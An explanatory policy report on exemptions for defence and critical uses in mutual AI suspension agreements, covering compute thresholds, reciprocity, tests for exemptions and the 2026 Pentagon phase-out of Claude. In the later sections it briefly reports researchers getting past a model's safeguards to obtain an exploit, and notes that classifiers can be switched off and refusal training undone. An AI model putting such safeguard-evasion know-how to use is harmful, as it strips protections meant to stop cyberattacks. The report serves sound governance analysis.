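# National-security and critical-use exemptions in mutual agreements to suspend AI

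## What a mutual AI suspension covers and what an exemption changes

A mutual AI suspension is an agreement between states or between companies to stop training, releasing or running certain AI systems. Each party complies on condition that the others do. An exemption is any rule that lets a party continue doing something the suspension otherwise forbids. Exemptions would most likely cover defence, intelligence, health care and infrastructure such as power grids. No mutual suspension appears to be in force anywhere, so drafters have to work from proposals, calculations about computer chips, and the history of treaties on other dangerous goods.

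Suppose that two rival states agree to halt work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each closes its large development projects and lets the other's inspectors into its commercial data centres. Each also keeps one defence cluster of 10,000 AI chips running, saying that its air defences and military networks now depend on it. The agreement allows both clusters, but neither state can see inside the other's, and the chips that run an old model to sort radar returns could also train a new one. Each government must then decide how long to hold back its own companies when it cannot fully check what the other says about its cluster.

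### Training, inference and the units of computing

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets or changes the weights. Inference runs the finished model without changing the weights, as when chips compute an answer from a user's question or a sensor's image. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file.

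Drafters usually measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a cluster is measured by its speed, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The largest training run that a cluster could have completed is its capacity multiplied by the time it runs, minus the operations wasted.

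*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for a cluster of 16 H100s. It assumes that the chips run at 8-bit precision, which about doubles their speed, and that half the capacity does useful work. Such a cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, the level above which the paper proposes to ban training. On the same assumptions, each of the 10,000-chip defence clusters in the example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours.

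### New training, new releases and systems already in use

A suspension can forbid new training, new releases, or the operation of systems already in use. An exemption has a different effect in each case, and a request for "continued defence use" may obscure which activity the applicant wants exempted.

An exemption for training creates a new capability, and the resulting weights remain after the permission expires. The definition of training matters because developers often train a finished model further, a step called post-training, to fit it to a task or improve its reasoning. A ministry that asks only to "update" its existing system may be asking for post-training, which can produce a substantially stronger model if given enough computing power.

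A ban on releases restricts the distribution of a model that the developer may already have finished. An exemption for a health service or an army changes who has the model, but does not make it more capable. A release ban alone also does not stop the developer from using the model in-house, for example to speed up its own AI research. Two states that suspend only releases could therefore both comply fully while their laboratories continue to advance AI.

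The case for exemptions is strongest for systems already in use, because halting them would do the most immediate harm. A hospital that reads scans with a model, for example, would lose that service on the day the halt began. An exemption for use doesn't let a party do anything it couldn't do the day before. The danger is in what else the operator could use the system for, which depends on how capable the system already is.

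Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing models running because developers had openly released the weights of many of them, and a ban on their use was therefore not feasible. They also judged that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem enough to advance the creation of superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They conceded that an agreement would have to control inference too, by more invasive means, if a model could do catastrophic harm through inference or automate much of AI development. This concession matters more in late 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have asked for ways to pace automated AI development. A drafter who copies the 2025 text should first check whether its judgement about existing models still holds, because a model that the draft leaves alone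 might now need an exemption.

### The forms an exemption can take

A *scope exclusion* puts a whole field outside the agreement. If the suspension does not apply to national defence, the owner of a defence cluster need not declare that the cluster exists, how large it is or what it runs, and a rival state cannot invoke the agreement to challenge or inspect it. States find this form of exemption the easiest to accept for themselves, but it gives the other side the least information.

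A *critical-use exemption* keeps the field inside the agreement but permits one named use to continue, because stopping it would do serious harm and no substitute is ready. The permission can specify the model, the chips, the purpose and an end date. In the example, each state would declare its cluster, say which model it runs there for air defence, and accept that any other work on those chips is a breach. The rival would then have a specific description to test, though it would still have to find out whether that description is true.

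*Lighter verification of sensitive sites* keeps the same prohibitions but relaxes the checking. A defence cluster may do only what a commercial cluster may do, but foreign inspectors see less of it. This counts as an exemption because the suspension would otherwise forbid anyone to run so large a cluster without full inspection. It gives nobody permission to train anything, but it reassures the other party little more than a permission would, because that party cannot check whether the ban is being followed.

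The forms can overlap. A state may hold a critical-use exemption for a cluster and also insist on lighter inspection there. The effect of an exemption also depends heavily on who decides whether its conditions are met. Under a self-judging clause, the party invoking the exemption decides, so a critical-use exemption can come close to a scope exclusion in practice. All of these arrangements leave room for disguised defection, in which a party carries on forbidden work under the name of an exemption.

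### Why reciprocity makes an exemption costlier

When a legislature bans a pesticide but exempts one crop, courts and inspectors enforce the ban, so growers of other crops must obey it whether or not they trust the exempt farmers. If some exempt farmers cheat, the harm is roughly that of the extra pesticide, and everyone else must still obey the ban.

States in a mutual suspension have no such authority above them. Each holds back because it believes the others are doing the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies, and the model also fits states. All players do better if all show restraint than if none does, but each fares worst by showing restraint alone. An exempt cluster makes it hard for a government to know whether the others are also showing restraint or it is doing so alone.

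Suppose that, compared with racing, a state gains *B* if it holds back and the other side is honest, and loses *L* if it holds back and the other side is cheating. If the state puts the probability of cheating at *p*, holding back is worthwhile only while (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently while *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the state stops holding back once it puts the chance of cheating above 10 per cent. Real governments do not decide by formula, and nobody has measured these quantities. But in this rough calculation the decision depends on what the state believes about the other side's conduct, not on the conduct itself. An exemption that raises *p* from 5 to 15 per cent would therefore end the restraint in this example even if every exempt chip were doing exactly what its owner declared.

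The size of *L* depends partly on how close the rivals are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. With a gap that short, even a brief hidden programme could change which country leads.

Reciprocity also means that a party can rarely write an exemption for itself alone. A negotiator who obtains generous wording for her own country's defence clusters gives the rival's clusters the same wording, and must accept how the rival interprets it. Each party therefore has to judge a clause by whether it would accept the other side using it. Domestic legislatures don't face this test, so exemptions that work tolerably in national law may not work well in a treaty.

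### A draft agreement to work from

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, proposed an agreement detailed enough for a drafter to test an exemption against each article. It aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence until that is safe, possibly for decades. They describe its numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

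The United States and China make up the initial Executive Council, which may later admit other states. The Council makes active decisions by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules, and any Council member can veto the Body's decisions. The Director-General can change a computing threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

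| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any smaller training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| A cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |

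The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August of that year, took about three times as much. By one count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of 2025. The limit on post-training is tighter because these models already exist. People may keep using them but may not do large-scale post-training on them.

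Before starting a training run in the monitored band, a party must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of how much computing the run will need. Both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They settled on limiting computing, measured in FLOP, which is fairly easy to define and count. The weakness of this limit is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would match one that needed 27 times as much computing at the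 start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. An exemption for a defence laboratory could apply to those research rules as well as the computing limits, and a laboratory that finds a better algorithm may weaken the agreement without crossing a FLOP threshold.

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, makes the training limits enforceable because smaller clusters are too slow for a forbidden run to be practical. Each party has 120 days to move its larger clusters into facilities that it declares to the Technical Body, and must then update its register at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they stand together, if fast links connect them, or if they share a workload, so an owner cannot avoid the rules by splitting a large installation into small cabinets in the same building.

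These rules also cover military clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but argue that someone must still verify that military and intelligence data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work. One clause of the draft lets the Technical Body authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology, and another adapts verification to sites that are sensitive for national security.

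### Where things stand in December 2026

Three developments of 2026 come up often in discussions of an AI halt. None of them is a mutual suspension.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers argue that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not call for a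 stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They want the means of a suspension to exist before anyone has to decide on one, and they leave open what it would cover.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, goes much further but would bind only one country. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. The sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, and the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That threshold is ten times the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3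 would be illegal under the draft but fall outside the bill's pause.

The bill covers more than training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before they begin and obtain its approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design biological weapons. It would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

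*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarised by Sanders and Casar when they announced it on 3 September, would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence and would create a new federal agency to enforce the ban. The summary leaves unclear whether the ban would bind government bodies, including the armed forces. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" may reach further, and a definition in the statute could settle the matter either way. If the final wording left government out, defence would gain a scope exclusion that nobody had openly proposed. A foreign government would want to check how the statute defines those terms before deciding whether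 to match an American pause.

The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Such a pause raises the reciprocity problem, because a country that stops by statute commits to restraint before other countries do.

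After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That is a different subject from suspending AI. His account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also mentions other safeguards without naming them. The two governments have published no text and no means of checking compliance. For now, each side can decide for itself what counts as a "major" operation and how closely a person must be "involved".

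The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to train, release and run any AI they like. Bessent said it would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. On 16 November, four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

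## Deciding which uses need an exemption

A use needs an exemption only if the suspension would otherwise stop it. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing models running, so a hospital or an intelligence agency could keep using the model it already has without an exemption. If the parties also halted the use of their most capable models, every operator would have a reason to call its own system essential, and the drafter would need criteria strict enough to exclude some applicants.

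### Five questions for an applicant

The approving body can put five questions to an applicant, in this order:

1. What harm follows if the system stops? The applicant should name an injury to people or to a service they rely on. Slower paperwork and higher costs should not count, because the parties accepted losses of that kind when they agreed to suspend.
2. How soon does the harm begin? It may take minutes, or it may take a year to show up in the statistics.
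3. Can people or older software take over? A fallback can be slower and less accurate and still prevent serious harm.
4. Does the use need a frontier model? If a smaller model that the suspension permits would do the job, the operator should switch to it.
5. How long would a replacement take? The answer determines how long the exemption has to last.

Asking the questions in this order saves work and protects secrets. An applicant can answer the first two by describing its service, and many weak claims should fail there. The later questions require it to disclose more about its staff, software and model.

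These answers determine how long an exemption needs to last. If the suspension gives operators *N* days' notice, the fallback can hold off serious harm for *F* days after the switch-off, and a replacement takes *R* days from the date of the notice, the exemption has to cover *R* − *N* − *F* days. With 120 days' notice, a fallback that lasts 30 days and a replacement that takes 210, the operator needs a 60-day exemption. If the result is zero or less, it needs none. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that depending on a system is not enough to establish the need for an exemption.

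Heavy use of an AI system is weak evidence that the work depends on it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who refuses to see any staff product that has not gone through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn the skill. That office would log constant use whether or not the work required it. An applicant can offer better evidence by describing what happened during its last AI outage, or by switching the system off for a week under observation.

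### Hospitals and power grids

If a hospital uses AI to help read mammograms and the tool stops, some cancers will be missed or found later, starting with the next day's scans. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that in MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found by 29 per cent. Radiologists can take over from the AI, but they would need to do almost 80 per cent more readings for the same number of women, and the extra detections would be lost. A well-staffed clinic could probably manage this for some months, but one that had let its radiologists go could not.

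Even so, the claim fails on the fourth question, because the Swedish clinics used a specialised image-reading system, not a frontier model, and a suspension based on computing thresholds would probably not affect it. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to draft notes or suggest diagnoses may well be using a frontier model, but there is little public evidence that patients would come to serious harm without it, since doctors did the same work unaided a few years ago.

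Power-grid control appears to have the strongest case for an exemption on the first two questions, because operators have to match supply to demand continuously and a failure can cut power to hospitals and water pumps within minutes. But operators balance the grid mainly with conventional control software and human dispatchers. AI helps them forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and they have older statistical methods for both.

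The best-known recent use of a frontier developer's AI in an American grid is for planning. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the largest US grid, announced that it would work with Google and its sister project Tapestry to speed up applications to connect new power plants. Stopping that work would delay new plants but would not cause an immediate blackout. There is little evidence that any large grid depends on a frontier model for real-time control. An operator that requests an exemption because it has such a dependence should identify the control action that would fail and explain why its previous software cannot perform it.

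### Cyber defence and intelligence analysis

Cyber defence has a better claim to need a frontier model. Anthropic began offering its Mythos model for defensive security work in April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the AI company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started to deploy the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

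Stopping could cause harm within days if attackers found a flaw that defenders no longer had the means to find first. Agencies relied on human analysts and older scanning tools until the spring of 2026, and both remain available. This weakens the claim that agencies depend on Mythos, and no published figures show how many attacks it has prevented. However, returning to the older tools would not restore the level of security agencies had in March if attackers kept using AI. Criminals are not parties to any agreement, and nobody can recall model weights that they have already downloaded.

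A drafter might therefore accept the claim but limit the exemption to finding and patching flaws in named systems. The exempt model could still find flaws in a rival's systems, so its capabilities matter as much as the exemption's stated purpose.

The best public evidence of dependence on AI comes from intelligence analysis, mostly from the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Palantir, a defence technology company, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Officials told the BBC that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible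 military targets.

Analysts can do this work without AI, but more slowly. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the US military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in its war with Iran. He said AI was doing work that used to take days, so the next strike might follow in under four hours.

A rival state would regard slower American targeting as a benefit rather than a harm, and would hardly accept it as grounds for an exemption. The same rival might accept an exemption for early warning, because a government that cannot tell whether it is under attack may fire first by mistake. An agency that uses one model for both targeting and early warning should have to make the case for each use separately.

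### The US government's phase-out of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude because of a procurement dispute. This is the closest there has been to a real trial of switching off an AI system that a military relied on. Unlike in a mutual suspension, no rival suspended any AI in return, and the Pentagon could replace Claude with other frontier models.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that its services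 would continue for no more than six months. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Anthropic's models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the General Services Administration suspended them on the day of the order, and that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Asking employees to do this before the decision would have been more useful. The speed suggests that these agencies did not depend heavily on Claude, though nobody appears to have measured what they lost.

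The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products allowed exemptions. A memo from Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies (dated 6 March by the press and 5 March by the court) gave military units 180 days to remove the products and contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. Davies wrote that she alone could grant exemptions, and would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", CBS News reported. Each applicant had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risks. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she would authorise exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

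These terms resemble part of the five-question test. "Mission-critical" concerns the harm, and "no viable alternative" covers both the fallback and the choice of model. The quoted terms do not require an applicant to estimate how soon the harm would begin or how long a replacement would take. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. It is not publicly known whether any unit applied or whether Davies granted any exemption.

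The general deadline moved instead. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the dates through successive orders:

| Order | Date by which Claude had to go |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

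The second memo gave every unit almost four more weeks without asking them to show they needed it. Davies may have issued it for reasons other than operational need. A week earlier the district court had temporarily blocked the designation, and the new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. But an extension for everyone can hide the dependence that an exemption process is supposed to reveal, and drafters should expect governments to prefer an extension to that process.

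Removal was slow for several reasons. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Many contractors also had trouble finding where they used Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and the end user may not know which model a product uses. An operator cannot apply to exempt AI systems it cannot list, so a suspension would need an inventory before its deadlines start.

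Accounts of the outcome conflict. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven.

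The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition. Both accounts could be partly true if some Maven users had switched and others had not. In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude, and he replied "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses. Although the press and the courts can question American officials in public, it is still unclear when the use stopped. A foreign government trying to judge an exempt military system would usually have less information.

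Two courts also disagreed about whether the government had justified the exclusion. Before designating a supplier under the statute at issue in California, Hegseth had to find in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that he had repeated the required words without discussing any such measure. It also found that he had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its public criticism.

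The Pentagon had made a second designation under another law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it, citing the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

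These rulings concern the exclusion of a supplier, but an exemption clause could have the same problem. If a clause only requires an official to declare that no alternative exists, the official can copy the statute's wording. The clause should require the applicant to list the alternatives it tried and say how each performed.

About seven months passed between Trump's order and the Pentagon's statement that it had stopped using Claude. Complying with a suspension could take longer, because the Pentagon could switch to other companies' models when it dropped Claude. It had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael told reporters that some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The military evidently did not need Claude in particular, but the phase-out did not test whether it needed some frontier model. A suspension that halted the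 use of all such models would send analysts back to older software and manual work, which nobody has publicly tried on this scale.

### Whether to allow any exemption

Some people would not give governments an exemption even if they passed the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took that position in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a March 2023 essay in *Time*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the closure of large chip clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He expects a sufficiently capable AI built with present methods to kill everyone, no matter who built it or why. He also wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, which a military exemption would make hard to believe. He was willing to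 consider one exception, for models trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated the matter.

Readers who share Yudkowsky's premise will find it hard to reject a rule without exemptions, because no harm from switching off a present-day system compares with human extinction. A government that thinks the danger is smaller or more distant will give more weight to the immediate harm of switching systems off. Under either view, the rule has a practical advantage, because inspectors who find a large training run do not have to determine its purpose. Its main weakness is that a state that believes its air defences depend on AI may refuse to sign, or may sign and hide the system.

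Scher and colleagues agree with much of this account of the danger but permit application-specific work such as medical diagnosis. They want to keep the benefits of current AI and would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Developing a system that only reads mammograms does neither. Their position is harder to apply to a medical product made by post-training a general-purpose model, because the product may keep most of that model's abilities. An exemption for "medical AI" would cover both products. A drafter can separate them by defining the permitted system by its size and training data as well as its purpose.

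Defence officials usually argue that they cannot stop because others will not. In October 2026, 17 former national-security officials warned that excluding Anthropic could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. Michael made a related point when he said that relying on one model had been a mistake, because the leading developer changes every month or even every week. Neither was discussing a mutual suspension, but both arguments would come up in negotiating one.

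Michael's concern would be much weaker if a suspension worked, because frontier AI would stop advancing and an existing system would fall behind more slowly. The fear that a rival party will cheat is more serious, but a defence exemption does not remove it, because the rival receives the same exemption. Countries outside the agreement are a reason to keep existing defences running, but less of a reason to train stronger models until one of those countries comes close to doing so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would leave some time to reconsider an exemption for training.

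The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubts that states would comply at all. It argues that the leading powers do not trust one another enough to stop and would not want to open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Each would also have a strong incentive to defect, and the others could not force a large power to comply even if they caught it cheating. The group believes an effective moratorium would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

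These objections conflict when applied to exemptions, because lighter inspection of sensitive sites would ease the worry about secrets but deepen the distrust. The group's claim that every government and every firm would have to comply is disputable, because a government without enough chips cannot train a frontier model whatever it decides. The group's point about enforcing an agreement against a large power is harder to answer.

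The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, replies that a coalition controlling the chip supply could restrain countries outside it. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three companies, from South Korea and the United States, dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies withheld these products, outsiders would have to train AI on a shrinking stock of old chips. The team proposes that the coalition respond to a forbidden project first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware.

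The team concedes that a single project outside the coalition could defeat the purpose, and that partial adoption slows the most careful developers while reckless ones continue. It also grants that better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though it expects this to take a country with little computing power many years.

The argument is fairly convincing for countries that hold few chips. It does not apply to models that outsiders have already downloaded, so there is still a case for some cyber-defence exemption. It also leaves open how the coalition would restrain the United States or China, because each already holds many chips and the plan needs both as members. Their compliance would depend on what each can verify about the other and what each fears would happen if the agreement collapsed.

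The plan also gives some government agencies a new reason to ask for exemptions. The coalition would rely on its members' intelligence services to find secret projects abroad and on their cyber forces to disrupt those projects, so these agencies could argue that the agreement cannot work without them. The agencies should still have to answer the third and fourth questions, because the team's proposed methods include tracking chips, inspecting sites and protecting whistleblowers, and people can do much of that work without a frontier model.

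## Working out how much capability an exemption leaves running

An applicant that passes the five questions has shown that a service should continue, but the parties must still work out how much AI capability will continue with it. That depends on what else the exempt model can do and how much computing power its operator is allowed to use, and an application headed "air defence" or "cyber security" might not mention either.

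### Exempting a use and exempting a model

An exemption can cover a use, such as finding flaws in one power company's software, or a model, in which case the holder may run a particular set of weights for any purpose. The two are nearly equivalent for a system that only reads mammograms. They differ greatly for a general-purpose model, because the weights that find software flaws can also plan an attack, summarise intercepted messages or write code for training another model.

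On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations for defensive cyber work. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). With Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous cyber work, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards.

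An operator that holds the weights and runs its own chips can switch the classifiers off. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training can usually undo that. A ministry that promised to use Fable 5 only for hospital administration would still have a model that can do most of what Mythos 5 can. A rival should therefore rate an exempt model by what it can do without its safeguards, whatever use the exemption is for.

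The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude. If a government wrote that demand into a suspension, it would in effect exempt the model. The other party could call almost nothing a breach, because a government usually decides for itself what its own law allows. Armed forces can fairly reply that they cannot list in advance every task a crisis will bring.

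### Why exempt systems may be the strongest

Security agencies tend to ask for the best model available, partly because they expect their opponents to use it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had already called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The NSA apparently did not settle for another company's model, despite the Pentagon's procurement ban and the resulting court case.

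The NSA's red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses, used Mythos until June, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Breaking into someone else's network takes much the same skill. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations. If China had accepted an American exemption for cyber defence, such reports, whether or not accurate, would make it doubt the bargain.

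A lead held under an exemption also becomes more valuable when everyone else stops. In a race, a lead lasts only until the next company catches up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During a two-year suspension, the owner of the best exempt model would stay ahead for two years without doing anything. An owner with permission to train could extend the lead while its rivals were suspended. Anthropic warned in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", in a passage that Goldstein quotes.

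Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues has exceptions, for activities such as medical technology, that may allow supervised training runs larger than the general ban permits. A model trained under such an exception could use more computing power than any other new model the parties may lawfully build.

Many critical uses, such as reading scans and controlling a power grid, don't need anything that strong. The June dispute over Fable 5 also produced some evidence about cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5,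 one of Anthropic's small models.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the government to restore its products. It also claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Both claims can be true if older models are good enough for routine scanning and only the search for difficult, unknown flaws needs the strongest model. In that case, an agency that applies for an exemption for "cyber defence" as a whole would be asking for more capability than most of its work requires.

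### What a 10,000-chip cluster could train

The two rival states in the opening example each kept a defence cluster of 10,000 AI chips. If the chips are H100s, each cluster would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 chips extends easily to a cluster of this size.

On the draft's assumptions of 8-bit precision and half the capacity doing useful work, each chip contributes about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The length of a training run is then

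days = *C* / (8.5 × 10^19 × *n* × *s*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips and *s* is the share of the cluster that the operator gives to training. With 16 chips and nothing else running, the formula returns the draft's own figures. A cluster of 10,000 is 625 times as fast.

| Size of training run | Whole cluster | One fifth of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 17 minutes | 1.4 hours |
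| 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 days | 5.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 59 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 days | 1.6 years |

The draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that an operator permitted to run an existing frontier model could exceed in an afternoon. The whole cluster would need about six days to match the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model whose training Scher and colleagues estimate used roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. After 12 days, it would reach the Sanders and Casar bill's threshold for an "advanced" system.

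The right-hand column may be more realistic. An operator could use four fifths of the cluster for the air-defence work it declared and still use the rest to train a 10^25 FLOP model in two months. A rival could not rule this out by confirming that the air-defence work was genuine.

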